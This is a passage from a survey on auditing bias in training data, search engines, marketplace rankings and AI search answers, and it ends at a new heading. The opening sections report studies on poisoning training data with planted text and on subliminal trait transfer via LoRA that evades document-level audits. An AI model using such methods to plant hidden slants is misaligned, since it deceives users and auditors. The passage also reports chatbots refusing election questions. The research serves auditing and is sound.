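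The filters did not remove pages with planted comments significantly more often than pages with ordinary comments. This fits Gururangan and colleagues' finding that a quality filter's scores have little to do with accuracy.

Graf and colleagues also trained small models on data containing a little text that favoured one company over a competitor, and the models came to favour that company. Ordinary post-training then removed much of the effect. The smallest model kept about 40% of it, while the larger ones kept less than 15%. Even the largest model was tiny by commercial standards, so it is unclear how much of the effect would remain in a commercial model.

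### Traits that no document shows

An auditor who knows what to search for can find a planted comment because its claim is written out. In subliminal learning, however, a "student" model picks up a trait from text written by a "teacher" model, even though nothing in the text refers to the trait. Cloud and colleagues reported the effect in 2025, and *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) investigates when it occurs.

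In one experiment, researchers told a teacher model that it loved a certain animal and asked it to continue lists of random three-digit numbers. They kept 10,000 answers that contained only correctly formatted numbers. They then trained a student model on these answers without showing it the instruction about the animal, and asked it 50 questions, such as what its favourite animal was, 100 times each.

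One of the animals was the wolf. Before training on the number lists, Qwen2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers. Afterwards, the share reached 97.9% in the most favourable conditions.

The effect depended heavily on the system prompt, a short text that tells a model what it is before a conversation starts. Qwen's standard prompt names the model and its maker. The researchers also tried an empty prompt and one that called the model ChatGPT. The table shows how often the students mentioned wolves with one size of LoRA add-on.

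| System prompt in training | Tested with Qwen prompt | Tested with ChatGPT prompt | Tested with empty prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 50.4% | 19.9% | 12.9% |
| ChatGPT | 0.7% | 95.7% | 13.0% |
| Empty | 2.3% | 18.8% | 16.0% |

The two very high figures come from students trained and tested with the same named prompt. In the ChatGPT column, the other two students both scored about 19%, so the ChatGPT prompt alone may encourage talk of wolves.

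The size of the LoRA add-on, set by its "rank", also matters. For a block of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, full training can adjust about 16.8 million numbers, while an add-on of rank 8 has 65,536. With the Qwen prompt, the share of wolf answers rose from 20.8% at rank 8 to 50.4% at rank 32, then fell to 10.3% at rank 512. The effect disappeared when the researchers trained all the weights. The effect also appeared in Google's Gemma 3 but not in Meta's Llama 3.1.

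Nief and colleagues cite work showing that the trait is transferred through the few places where the teacher's preference changes which digit it writes. A student whose training ignores those places does not pick up the trait. In the Qwen experiments, the student stored most of the effect at the word "Qwen" in the prompt. Switching off the add-on at that word alone removed nearly all of the effect.

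They conclude that subliminal learning is a fragile side effect of LoRA. Their evidence is good for open models, but it is less clear whether the conclusion holds for commercial ones. Cloud and colleagues found strong and consistent effects in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 using OpenAI's training service, and OpenAI does not say how that service trains models. The experiments dealt mostly with favourite animals, so they don't show that a political slant would spread as easily.

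Even a fragile effect like this limits what auditors can learn by reading training data one document at a time. A human reader or a political classifier would judge every list in the wolf experiment neutral, so a count of slanted documents would come to zero. The signal exists only in small differences in how often certain digits appear across many lists. To recognise these differences, an auditor would have to know what the teacher would have written without its preference.

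This matters because developers increasingly train models on text from other models, as the Olmo 3 team did. For such data, an auditor needs to know which model wrote the text and what instructions it had. Testing the finished model can reveal a slant only under the right conditions. The student that mentioned wolves in 95.7% of its answers with the ChatGPT prompt did so in only 0.7% with the Qwen prompt, so an auditor who used only the Qwen prompt would have missed the preference.

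## Finding a lean in search and marketplace rankings

In a query audit, researchers send queries to a search engine and examine which sources it links to and in what order. The result depends heavily on which queries they send and how they score the links.

### Running a query audit

*Search engines in polarized media environment* (Makhortykh, Rorhbach and colleagues, 2025) audited Google and Bing in the months before the 2024 US presidential election. It used a dozen queries, some neutral (such as "elections united states"), some naming Republicans and some naming Democrats. Program-controlled browsers simulated users by typing the queries, then saved the first page of results.

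In the final weeks, 120 of these users searched every day, 20 from each of six US locations. All 20 users at a location sent a query at the same moment, because search engines constantly test small random changes and can show two identical users different pages. After each query, the program closed the browser and deleted its cookies so that one search could not affect the next. The team collected 305,901 results in total.

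Location made a difference of only a few percentage points. Timing mattered more, at least for the news box that Google placed above its ordinary results. Two days before the election, the share of left-leaning outlets in that box was 13.5 points higher for Democratic queries than for Republican ones. The next day it was 17.8 points lower, so an auditor who checked the box on a single day could have found a gap in either direction.

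A clean browser shows the ranking that everyone shares, but real users have accounts and search histories. In *Auditing Partisan Audience Bias within Google Search*, Robertson, Jiang and colleagues (2018) had 187 volunteers install a browser extension that recorded their result pages. These pages are more realistic but harder to compare, because people search for different things at different times.

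The auditor then scores each result. Makhortykh and colleagues looked up news outlets in a database of political leanings. Other researchers work out a source's leaning from who shares it on social media, ask people to read the pages, or count the parties and politicians in the headlines. Finally, the auditor weights each score by the result's position in the ranking.

### Separating the pool from the ranking

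A slanted result page may come from the ranking or from the pool of items that match the query. Kulshrestha, Zafar and colleagues (2017), in *Quantifying Search Bias*, separate the two with three measures:

- Input bias is the average score of all the items in the pool.
- Output bias is the average of the running means down the page, where the running mean at each position is the average score of the results up to that point.
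- Ranking bias is output bias minus input bias.

Suppose a pool contains two items that favour one party (+1) and two that favour the other (−1), and the search engine puts both +1 items first.

| Position | Score | Running mean |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | +1 | 1.00 |
| 3 | −1 | 0.33 |
| 4 | −1 | 0.00 |

The output bias is (1 + 1 + 0.33 + 0) / 4 = 0.58. The input bias is zero, so all of the output bias comes from the ranking. The reverse order gives −0.58.

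Averaging the running means gives the first of four results 52% of the total weight and the last one 6%. On a page of 20 results, the first gets 18% and the last 0.25%. These weights come from the formula, not from measurements of where people click, so a different formula would give a different bias score for the same page.

No order of these four items scores zero. Even if the two sides alternate, the side that comes first leads by 0.33. A single page can therefore look slanted when the engine has no lean.

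Kulshrestha and colleagues applied the method to Twitter's search engine during a week in December 2015 when both parties held presidential debates. They recorded the top 20 results for each of 25 queries every ten minutes. Twitter also let them collect the pool of 8.2 million tweets containing the search terms. They scored each tweet from −1 (Republican) to +1 (Democratic) based on its author's likely politics, which they inferred from the accounts the author followed.

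| Query | Input bias | Ranking bias | Output bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hillary Clinton | 0.03 | 0.18 | 0.21 |
| Donald Trump | 0.19 | 0.10 | 0.29 |
| Jeb Bush | 0.09 | −0.40 | −0.31 |
| republican debate | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.53 |
| rep debate | 0.40 | −0.09 | 0.31 |

The tweets about Jeb Bush, a Republican candidate, came slightly more from Democrats, but the top results came mostly from Republicans. Twitter could have produced this without a political rule, because popular tweets about Bush tended to come from Republicans. When the researchers sorted the tweets only by number of retweets, the ranking bias for Bush was −0.46, close to the −0.40 in Twitter's actual ranking.

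A positive score describes the politics of the people who wrote the tweets, not whether the results were good for the Democrats' candidate or bad for the Republicans'. The method identified the right party for about 86% of users who stated their politics in their profiles. An author's politics usually matched the content of strongly partisan tweets but had little or no relationship to the content of mildly partisan ones.

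Outsiders can rarely repeat this with web search because they cannot collect every page that Google considered for a query. Most audits of web search therefore measure only the output and compare it with another baseline.

### Why audits of Google disagree

Separate audits of Google have found no partisan lean, a lean to the left, and a lean to the far right. These findings can all be correct because the researchers sent different queries, scored different things, and used different baselines.

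For *Search Media and Elections* (2019), Metaxa, Park and colleagues searched daily for the names of all candidates for federal office in the 2018 US elections, collecting more than 4 million links over six months. According to Stanford University's *Search results not biased along party lines, Stanford scholars find*, they classed some 44,000 Twitter users as liberal or conservative by whether they retweeted Hillary Clinton or Donald Trump, then scored news sources by how often these users shared them. Most sources were centrist, with somewhat more on the centre-left. Searches for Democratic and Republican candidates returned largely similar sources, but searches for challengers returned much more partisan ones than searches for sitting members.

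The baseline here is equal treatment of the two parties' candidates. This largely cancels out any lean in the press, since the same newspapers cover candidates from both parties. But it would miss a preference for left-leaning outlets that affected every candidate equally. The researchers left out social media, campaign websites and encyclopedias because they could not score those sites meaningfully, and such sites can fill much of a results page. *Searching for Elected Officials* (Wan, Guo and colleagues, 2025) examined searches for members of the House of Representatives in late 2020 and found that seven websites supplied 64.2% of all results. Twitter and Wikipedia were among the dominant sources.

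Makhortykh and colleagues counted left- and right-leaning outlets in search results. For every query, about half of the news sources leaned left and between 15% and 35% leaned right. Of the ten most common outlets, only Fox News leaned right.

These shares do not show that the ranking favours the left, because the study did not measure which sources were available for Google to show. A search engine that picked at random from the list of American news outlets that Ceron and colleagues used to check training corpora would show 79% left-leaning sources. The two sets of ratings are not directly comparable, but the example shows how much the conclusion depends on the available sources. Makhortykh and colleagues also suggest that search engines may have demoted some prominent right-leaning outlets as unreliable after controversies over their coverage of the 2020 election.

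The study's sample is also smaller than it looks, because twenty simulated users sending the same query from the same city at the same moment will mostly record the same page. The researchers' model accounted for similarity among each simulated user's results, but apparently not among results for the same query, so their confidence intervals are probably too narrow.

Damião, Almeida and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence of political bias in search engines and language models*, handled this better by treating the query as the unit of analysis. They first checked that bots sending the same query at the same time got very similar results, then averaged those results.

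Researchers audited Google, Bing, DuckDuckGo and Yahoo before the 2024 elections to the European Parliament and the US presidency. Their bots searched through home internet connections in five European countries and 15 US counties, using queries that named no party, such as "european parliament parties". The researchers counted which parties and politicians appeared in the headlines and web addresses on 4,358 first pages of search results.

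In Europe, all four engines mentioned the radical right more than any other political family, except Google in Germany and Austria. The radical right's share of Google's mentions was 30 percentage points above its share in the polls, 32 points above its share of seats after the previous election and 17 points above its share of mentions in popular news outlets.

Media coverage is the most demanding of these baselines because journalists already gave the radical right more attention than its electoral strength would suggest. It is also the study's closest measure of the pool. The 17-point gap suggests that the news supply alone does not explain the result. The gap could still come from what users search for or click on, or from parties' skill at getting their pages ranked highly.

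The finding is about visibility rather than support, since a headline attacking a far-right politician counts the same as one praising that politician. The figures also come from a minority of results. Only 7% of Bing's results in Europe mentioned a party or politician. That is about 200 results if each engine supplied a quarter of the total, and many of them were repeats.

In the US, the researchers also counted mentions of political issues and classed the issues by how much each party's voters cared about them. On Google, 83% of mentions concerned issues that mattered more to Republicans, while the other engines were fairly balanced. Google's figure fell to 62% without the economy, which the researchers had classed as a Republican issue although it matters to most voters.

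Auditors can reach different conclusions about the same page of results because they measure different things. Suppose a page is full of articles from left-leaning newspapers, with headlines such as "Far-right leader attacks EU climate target". An auditor who scores sources will record the page as left-leaning. One who counts mentions will add the articles to the radical right's total. One who asks whether the articles support the climate target may record them as neutral.

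Something like this may have happened in Germany, where Schultheiß, Niemann and Lewandowski (*Bias or Balance?*, 2026) studied Google and Bing before the same European election. They based 38 queries on statements from a voting advice website, such as "The EU should be allowed to levy its own taxes", and asked students whether each result agreed with the statement. Most results were neutral, and the rest were closer to the positions of left-leaning parties than those of right-leaning ones.

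However, the five students who judged each page often disagreed. Their agreement score was 0.158, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement, so their judgments only weakly support fine comparisons between parties.

### When ranking reduces a slant

A search engine's ranking can also partly offset a slant in the pages it returns. *Is Google Liberal on Immigration?* (Olsson, Madison and Ekström, 2025) collected the top 30 Google results for eight terms in eight Swedish municipalities, some run by parties friendly to immigration and others by parties opposed to it. Five students rated the 264 different pages. Overall, the pages were favourable to immigration, but the favourable ones tended to rank somewhat lower.

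Neutral pages from government websites and encyclopedias usually ranked highest. Petrova (2026) explains in *Does Google Search favor a liberal view on immigration?* that this made the ranked list less favourable to immigration than the same links unranked. In Kulshrestha and colleagues' terms, the input bias was positive and the ranking bias was negative.

But the pool in this study was Google's own top 30 pages, already chosen from a much larger number, so the study cannot show whether that choice created the favourable slant or reduced one that was already there. It also measured slant against a neutral baseline rather than against Swedish public opinion or everything written about immigration in Swedish.

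### How wording changes the results

In the Swedish study, searches for "diversity" and "integration" returned very favourable pages, while "Islam" returned neutral ones such as school study guides. "Crime and ethnicity" returned mixed and highly politicised results. An auditor who tested only one of these terms could have found a strong slant or almost none, depending on the term.

Small changes in the wording of a query can also change which way the results lean. On Twitter, "republican debate" and "rep debate" referred to the same event, but the ranking pushed the results towards Democratic authors for one phrase and towards Republican authors for the other. In the monthly searches of the 2024 US audit, left-leaning outlets made up a predicted 61.2% of Bing's news results for Democratic queries and 52.5% for Republican ones.

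People with different politics also type different queries. *The search query filter bubble* (Ekström, Madison and colleagues, 2023) found that people choose queries that match their own leaning, and that the query's leaning explained 36.3% of the variation in the results' leaning. *Searching for affirmation* (2025) likewise found that people with opposing attitudes used different words and got different results. The effect was smaller but still present when the researchers removed personalisation. A search engine could therefore give every user the same results for the same query and still show each side mostly its own views.

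*Social and Political Framing in Search Engine Results* (Poudel and Weninger, 2026) reports that ideological queries amplify slants that the engines already have. Auditors who send only neutral queries will miss this amplification. But if they send only ideological ones, they may blame the engine for a slant that began with the user.

The best list of queries would match what people type, weighted by frequency, but outsiders generally lack the data that search companies have on this. Asking voters is a partial substitute. *The Case for Voter-Centered Audits of Search Engines* drew on a survey of eligible US voters and found that they wanted a much wider range of information than audits had covered.

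### Search suggestions

Search engines also influence how people word their queries by suggesting completions. These suggestions are hard to audit because each query produces at most about ten, usually only a few words long.

Haak and Schaer (2022), in *Auditing Search Query Suggestion Bias Through Recursive Algorithm Interrogation*, built "suggestion trees" from Google's search suggestions. They typed in a politician's name, first alone and then followed by each letter from a to z, and recorded up to 270 suggestions in all. They then entered each suggestion as a new query and repeated the process up to eight levels deep. They removed branches that had drifted to another subject, such as a town with the same name as a minister.

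This produced 21,407 suggestions for 55 German politicians, and the researchers sorted them into politics, places and personal matters. Serving ministers had more political suggestions and fewer personal ones, while former ministers had more personal ones. Women had more suggestions about politics and fewer about places than men did.

These differences are small, and the evidence for them is weak. The published results cover 16 tests, and the smallest p-value is 0.015. A Bonferroni correction would require a p-value below about 0.003, so none of the differences would pass.

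Google and Bing may also differ in how they slant search suggestions. Conference notes on snurb.info describe a study of politicians' names in which Google offered a somewhat larger number of biased suggestions, but Bing's biased suggestions were more strongly biased on average. On both engines, biased suggestions tended to appear further down the list.

Search suggestions are prone to feedback loops because they depend on earlier searches. In 2012 Bettina Wulff, the wife of a former German president, took legal action against Google over suggestions that linked her name with defamatory terms. Haak and Schaer describe how media coverage of the case led more people to search for those terms and click on them.

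### Does a shop favour its own products?

Amazon sells its own products alongside those of other companies and decides the order in which shoppers see them. Favouring one's own offers over comparable ones is called self-preferencing, and EU law restricts it on the largest platforms. Google could also favour its own offers when it ranks videos from YouTube, which it owns, against videos from rival sites.

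Haupt (2026), in *The Self Preferencing Prohibition as a Fairness Provision*, defines self-preferencing with a counterfactual: would the product rank differently if it did not belong to the platform? Outsiders cannot change who owns a product and search again, so they compare the platform's products with similar ones from other sellers. A typical study fits an equation like this:

position = a + b × (platform's own product) + c × price + d × rating + …

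The number b is the gap that remains after the equation accounts for price, customer ratings and anything else the auditor can observe. *Recommender systems and competitive harm* (Pires, 2025) discusses the economist Joel Waldfogel's study of 8 million Amazon search results, in which Amazon's own products ranked about 24 positions higher than similar products from other sellers.

The main difficulty is measuring quality. Amazon's products may arrive sooner, break less often or suit more buyers in ways that ratings do not capture. A fair ranking would then put them higher, and an auditor using the equation would mistake their better quality for favouritism. Adding more variables does not always help. If a high position brings a product more sales and therefore more reviews, adjusting for the number of reviews will hide part of the favouritism.

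Statistics cannot settle whether to adjust for delivery speed. An auditor who considers speed a legitimate reason for a higher position should adjust for it, treating it as what fairness researchers call a resolving variable. Another auditor may regard a bonus for fast delivery as a disguised bonus for goods from Amazon's own warehouses. Speed would then be a proxy for ownership, and that auditor should not adjust for it. The two could get different values of b from the same data.

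Waldfogel also found that the gap shrank after the EU designated Amazon a "gatekeeper", which made it subject to the ban on self-preferencing. The quality of Amazon's products is unlikely to have fallen at just that moment, so the change is stronger evidence of self-preferencing than the gap itself. However, Amazon may have changed its ranking or product range at the same time for other reasons.

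An outcome-based test avoids measuring quality directly. If a shop ranks its own products higher than they merit, those products should sell worse than others in the same positions. Haupt proposes a more general version of this test.

The test works less well when a product is either featured or not. Suppose a shop features other sellers' products only if it expects at least 50 sales per 1,000 views, but features its own at 40. Three products from other sellers qualify, with 50, 60 and 70 sales, as do three of the shop's own, with 40, 80 and 120. The shop's products average 80 sales and the others 60, so the test would show no favouritism even though the shop set a lower cutoff for itself. The auditor would have to compare the products that only just qualified, which requires knowing the cutoffs.

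Jürgensmeier and Skiera (2023) measured a product's visibility across the whole platform rather than its position in selected searches. A product at the top of a hundred rare searches may be less visible than one ranked fifth for "batteries". They ran two tests on three of Amazon's national marketplaces and found almost no evidence of self-preferencing.

That result is hard to reconcile with a gap of 24 positions, but the two studies measure different things. Amazon's products could rank higher in many rare searches but have no advantage in popular ones. The studies may also cover different products and periods. Applying both measures to the same data would show how much of the disagreement comes from the method.

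### What a fair ranking of products would look like

An unranked list makes no more sense as a baseline for a shop than for a search engine, so Franck and Peitz (2026), in *Foreclosure and Exploitation through Recommendation Power*, start from a simple scoring rule instead:

score = value to the user − α × price

The number α sets how much price counts in the ranking. Suppose product A is worth €100 to a shopper and costs €80, while product B is worth €70 and costs €40. With α = 0, price is ignored and A ranks first, by 100 to 70. With α = 1, the score is the shopper's gain, or worth minus price, and B ranks first, by 30 to 20.

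Neither ranking favours the shop's own products. If all products cost the same to make, α = 0 is the right choice for someone who cares equally about buyers and sellers, because the price only moves money from one to the other. Someone who cares only about buyers would choose α = 1.

Sellers also respond to the ranking rule. If the shop switched from α = 0 to α = 1, A's seller could regain first place by cutting the price below €70. An auditor who recalculated the ranking at today's prices would miss that price cut. Franck and Peitz warn that accounting for such reactions can reverse the conclusion about whether a ranking harms or benefits people.

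They also separate the question of whether a platform treats offers differently from the question of why. Their companion paper, *Recommendation Power*, lists the fifteen objectives other than independent advice in three groups:

- Six bring immediate value: earning more from other sellers' transactions, selling the platform's own offers, getting users to pay more, selling placement, creating space for advertising and learning users' preferences.
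- Five serve the platform's future: keeping users engaged, shaping their perceptions, steering demand to suit operations, making users depend on its other services and protecting its position between buyers and sellers.
- Four concern influence and welfare: persuading users on behalf of others, ideological or social influence, the public interest, and the platform's integrity and safety.

Comparing how a platform ranks its own products and other sellers' products tests only for self-preferencing. Franck and Peitz also list earnings from other sellers' transactions among a platform's objectives. Suppose a platform earns a 15% commission from one outside seller and 8% from another, and ranks the higher-paying seller first. Even a perfect test for self-preferencing would miss this slant, because the platform owns neither product. An auditor would need to know the commissions to detect it, and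 shoppers cannot see them.

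## Finding a lean in AI-written search answers

An ordinary results page lists several sources for users to choose from. An AI search answer is a single text with a few links, and it leaves out most of what the system found. An auditor has less to score than on a results page and must consider more steps that could have caused a lean.

### How a system writes a search answer

Most AI search systems go through roughly the same steps. Suppose someone asks whether rent control is a good idea.

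1. A language model turns the question into one or more searches. "Rent control housing shortage" and "rent control tenant protection" will bring back different pages.
2. A retriever, a program that finds pages likely to match a search, fetches candidates. Sites that block AI crawlers may drop out here.
3. A ranking model reorders the candidates and keeps the best few.
4. A language model reads those pages and writes a summary. It can give one side's case three sentences and the other side's half a sentence.
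5. The system adds links to some of the pages it used.

Miyazaki and Thompson (2026), in *Inside AI's election news diet*, followed five models through these steps. On each of the 18 days before the November 2026 US midterm elections, they asked each model the same simple question about all 35 Senate races. The models differed at the first step. Claude searched for polls in 30% of its answers and for the candidates' positions in 6%, while GPT and Gemini mostly searched for positions and hardly ever for polls. A voter who asked Claude probably heard more about who was ahead and less about what the candidates wanted to do.

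Users can't see which pages the system read and rejected, and they may not notice the ones it used. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy (2026) tested models on 140 Canadian news articles. It found that 52% of responses linked to at least one Canadian site, but only 28% named a Canadian source in the text.

### Telling the steps apart

One method is to compare the sources an answer cites with the ordinary results for the same query. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) sent Google 55,393 trending queries over 40 days and studied its AI Overviews, the summaries that Google often places above its results. Nearly 30% of the domains cited in the summaries did not appear on the first page of ordinary results, so an audit of the ordinary ranking misses many of the summaries' sources. This mismatch alone does not show a lean, because the system may have run extra searches. The researchers also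 found that 11% of the claims in the summaries were unsupported, so an audit needs to examine the summaries themselves as well as score the linked sites.

Auditors also repeat each query, because language models choose their words partly at random and the web changes daily, so two answers to the same question can differ. An auditor who finds that a model describes one candidate more warmly than another needs to know how much its descriptions of the same candidate vary. Miyazaki and Thompson's 15,750 answers average about five per model, race and day. They show precisely how the models handled that question, but little about how they would handle a different one.

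If researchers repeat queries over a longer period, the company may change the product before they finish. States United Democracy Center's *AI and Elections* found that around 2 February 2026, midway through the study, Google's AI began replacing written summaries with lists of links. The change seemed to affect election questions more than others.

The results also depend on how the auditor sends the questions. Many auditors use an API, which lets programs query a model directly. AlgorithmWatch's *In the run-up to the German federal state elections* (2024) analysed 107,021 chatbot answers collected this way. Google responded that the answers could not have been reproduced in its app or browser version, where Gemini blocked questions about elections. An audit through an API can therefore describe a product that few voters use.

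An auditor can separate the effects of retrieval and writing by changing the pages while keeping the question and model the same. In a hypothetical case, 70% of the pages a system retrieves support rent control, as do 75% of the arguments in its answer. When the auditor supplies an evenly split set of pages instead, 55% of the arguments support rent control. The writing step adds five points in both cases, so it accounts for five of the 25 points by which the original answer exceeded an even split, and the earlier steps account for the other 20. This test requires a model that accepts pages from the auditor, which many consumer products don't allow.

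### Google's summaries before three German elections

In July 2026, the NGO AlgorithmWatch sent Google almost 4,500 queries about the coming elections in Saxony-Anhalt, Berlin and Mecklenburg-Western Pomerania. It used an interface that gives researchers access to certain data under the EU's Digital Services Act. *Informationsroulette bei den Landtagswahlen* (Reuter, 2026) reports that Google showed AI Overviews much less often for questions about the elections than for non-political ones. Questions about polls never produced an overview, while questions about parties and candidates produced one 40–50% of the time. Overviews were also rarer for Saxony-Anhalt than for the other two states.

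AlgorithmWatch could find no system behind this and called it "information roulette". Clara Helming, who led the study, thinks the results point to deliberate decisions by Google. That is plausible for the polls, since a rate of zero is hard to explain without a rule. The 40–50% rate could come from a rule or from software that shows a summary only when the answer's confidence score is high enough.

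Almost half of the links in the overviews led to fewer than ten sources. Ordinary search results can also be concentrated on a few sources, as Wan and colleagues found for searches about members of the US House of Representatives. To show that the overviews narrow the range of sources, an auditor would therefore have to compare them with ordinary results for the same German queries.

Google's own YouTube appeared disproportionately often. It was also the most cited site in a study of 50,807 German health queries, described in Search Engine Journal's *Google Health AI Overviews Cite YouTube More Than Any Hospital Site*, so the pattern is not limited to elections. This could be self-preferencing, but YouTube hosts videos by broadcasters, hospitals and political parties, and a count of domains doesn't show who made the cited videos. A fairer test would compare how readily Google cites a video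 on YouTube and a similar video on a rival site.

AlgorithmWatch also found that the overviews often described candidates' positions in positive rather than neutral terms. In the newspaper article *KI und Demokratie*, Spielkamp and Helming (2026), both of AlgorithmWatch, write that some overviews amounted to a kind of voting recommendation. The organisation suspects sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with the person asking. This explanation is less convincing when the question expresses no opinion. The overviews may instead have picked up the tone of party websites, which were among the ten most cited sources. Positive wording favours a party only if its candidates get more of it than other parties' candidates do.

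Google replied that its AI search features show high-quality information from a diverse range of sources and rely on its core ranking and safety systems. It said the features are designed to be neutral and objective and do not appear for every search.

Uneven availability has since caused a dispute in the US. In October 2026, users noticed that AI Mode, Google's search chatbot, would not answer when asked who had won the 2020 presidential election. Molloy (2026), in *Why Wouldn't Google's AI Mode Say Who Won the 2020 Election?*, describes how journalists got direct answers to the same question when they routed their connections through other countries, including France, Canada and Taiwan. Because only the apparent location changed, this small audit showed that location made the difference, but it could not show why. Google called the refusal a technical gap, an explanation that nobody outside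 the company can check.

### Which sources the assistants cite

In Miyazaki and Thompson's study, most pairs of models shared fewer than 10% of their sources when answering the same question on the same day. About a quarter of GPT's citations were to government websites and almost a fifth to the candidates' own sites. More than half of Claude's were to news sites, and it almost never cited government or campaign sites. The news outlet cited most often was AP for GPT, Yahoo for Claude, PBS for Gemini and the New York Times for Grok.

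Given these differences, a finding about one assistant's sources may not apply to another's. A list of sources is also weak evidence of political slant, because a model can draw on a left-leaning newspaper and still write a right-leaning answer. Many audits of sources would count Grok's reliance on the New York Times as left-leaning. Yet according to The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026), Grok's biased answers mostly leaned right, whereas those of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini leaned left. The two findings come from different studies with different questions, so they may not describe the same behaviour.

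The Star reports that researchers asked the four chatbots more than 3,100 questions. In 35% of responses on foreign policy, the chatbots cited state-controlled media, such as China's Global Times or Russia's RT. State media can therefore influence an answer through retrieval even if a developer has removed all of it from the training data. The 35% figure counts any citation of a state outlet, whether the answer repeats the outlet's claims or cites it to show what a government says.

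Speakers of some languages also get worse answers. In February 2026, Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* gave six chatbots multiple-choice questions about same-day reporting from six BBC regional services. Average accuracy was between 88.9% and 91.3% for five services, but 79.3% for the Hindi service. The questions for each service came from different articles, so some of the gap may reflect harder questions.

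### Voting advice in Japan

The most detailed attempt to connect sources with advice is a study of Japan's February 2026 general election. In *Why Do AI Models Tell Left-Wing Voters to Support the Communist Party?*, Miyazaki and Hall (2026) invented voters who differed in gender, region and, in most cases, their position on one of 12 issues. They ran 36,300 queries telling five models to search the web and recommend one of 11 parties.

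When the invented voter opposed amending the constitution, the probability that a model recommended the Communist Party rose by 37 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. At least two other parties, Reiwa and the Social Democrats, were just as left-wing on this issue. When the voter stated no position, the models showed no consistent left-wing lean, and three of the five often recommended the governing Liberal Democrats.

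Miyazaki and Hall attribute the preference for the Communists to the fact that the party's website and its newspaper, Akahata, are open to everyone, while major Japanese newspapers block AI crawlers. The party's site was among the most cited, and when the researchers asked models to sort web addresses into journalism and public relations, the models sometimes classed party pages as news. If this explanation is right, newspapers that block crawlers to protect their copyright are giving parties more influence.

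The differences between models fit this explanation poorly. Party websites were the main type of source in 42.2% of GPT-5 Mini's responses. The version of Grok that searched only the web relied mainly on national newspapers in 48.0% of its responses, yet the Grok models showed the largest jumps towards the Communists. The researchers say that citations do not explain the differences between models. The models may also have learned in training to associate these positions with the Communist Party. Repeating the questions with the party's pages withheld would show how much those pages affect the answers.

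One part of the experiment does isolate retrieval, by running the same Grok model with web search alone and with web search plus posts from X. Adding X raised the share of recommendations for Reiwa by 1.9 percentage points and lowered those for the Liberal Democrats by 1.4 and the Communists by 1.0. The researchers attribute the shift to the added posts. On balance it was slightly to the left, although people in the US often expect material from X to push answers to the right.

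GPT-5 Mini also declined to recommend a party more often to voters with a right-leaning position (21.1%) than to those with a left-leaning one (16.4%). The rate was 37.9% for voters with the right-leaning position on foreign workers. An auditor who discards refusals would miss this difference.

### Two chatbots before the 2024 elections

Damião and colleagues' audit of search engines before the 2024 elections also covered ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot. Only Copilot could search the web. The researchers asked neutral questions, such as which European Parliament parties were best, and counted the parties, politicians and issues in the answers.

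In answers about the European election, ChatGPT mentioned the radical right more than any other political family, as did the search engines. ChatGPT gave the radical right a larger share of mentions than its polls or past results would predict, but no larger than its share of media coverage. Google gave it a larger share than its media coverage would predict. ChatGPT's lean could therefore simply reflect the news it learned from, but media coverage alone doesn't explain Google's. Both chatbots also mentioned the Greens more often than most of the baselines would predict.

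In the US, the chatbots rarely named parties or politicians. ChatGPT's choice of issues matched voters' priorities more closely than Google's did. Copilot's mix of issues resembled that of Bing, Microsoft's search engine, as one would expect if Copilot's emphasis came from the pages it retrieved. Comparing Copilot with ChatGPT can't confirm this, because they differ in more than web access.

The sample of chatbot answers is small. The paper gives the total as 205 in one place and 174 in another, compared with thousands of pages of search results. The larger total includes 128 answers about the European election, or about 13 for each chatbot in each country. The chatbots refused some questions, and refusal rates varied widely between countries, so the countries with the most refusals contributed less to the result.

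### A preference for machine-written text

Retrievers can also show source bias, which means they rank text written by a language model above human text with the same meaning. In *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text*, Huang, Bi and colleagues (2026) tested 13 neural retrievers on 14 datasets that pair human passages with machine-written versions designed to keep their meaning. Neural retrievers convert queries and passages into lists of numbers and compare the lists.

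Their score is the share of the top five results written by humans minus the share written by machines, with position i weighted by 1/log₂(1 + i). The first result counts 1, the second 0.63 and the fifth 0.39. If machine-written passages take positions 1, 2 and 4, they have 70% of the weight, and the score is 0.30 − 0.70 = −0.40. The table counts the tests in the published results with a negative score, which means a preference for machine-written text.

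| Type of retriever | Tests | Preferred machine text |
|---|---|---|
| Five trained on relevance labels | 70 | 70 |
| Five general-purpose models | 70 | 29 |
| Three trained without such labels | 42 | 16 |
| The same three after training on labels | 42 | 38 |

Source bias does not extend to the other types, which favoured human text more often than not. It had looked like a general property of neural retrievers because earlier studies had mainly tested the first type. Outsiders usually don't know which type a commercial search system uses.

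Even a consistent preference is often small. One retriever trained on labeled data scored −0.083 on MS MARCO, a widely used collection of search queries and passages. This means machine-written text received about 54% of the weight and human text 46%.

The last two rows of the table are the strongest evidence about the cause, because the retrievers are the same and only the training differs. A retriever trained on relevance labels learns to score passages that people have marked as relevant above other passages. Huang and colleagues found that the marked passages in MS MARCO were also more fluent than the rest, as machine-written text tends to be. A retriever can therefore learn to treat fluency as a sign of relevance. In eight of the 42 tests, though, the training moved the score towards human text, in one case from −0.273 to −0.004.

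The researchers measured fluency by perplexity, which is low when a language model can easily predict the next word. Across 57.6 million pairs of queries and passages, the correlation between perplexity and the retrievers' scores was at most 0.033 in absolute value, so perplexity explains at most about 0.1% of the variation. Such a small advantage might still decide the order of two passages that say the same thing. The explanation has better support from a change to the training, in which source bias fell when the researchers chose non-relevant examples that resembled the relevant ones in such surface features.

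Source bias helps whoever publishes the most machine-written text, such as a seller or a campaign that produces hundreds of fluent pages, so it has no political direction of its own. Huang and colleagues also warn of a feedback loop. Pages that rank higher get more readers and more copies, which could increase the share of machine-written text in the next crawl. Quality filters trained partly on chatbot conversations, like Olmo 3's, might add to this by keeping machine-written pages more readily than human ones. Models trained on the filtered text would then write some of the pages in the following crawl. The retrieval experiments measured only the first step, ranking, and did so with paired passages. On the real web, few machine-written pages compete with a human-written counterpart.

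## Testing recommendation feeds with simulated accounts

A recommendation feed responds to what a user has already watched, liked and followed, so an auditor can't test it by sending a query. Researchers instead create simulated accounts, give them different histories and compare what the feed shows each one.

### How the method works

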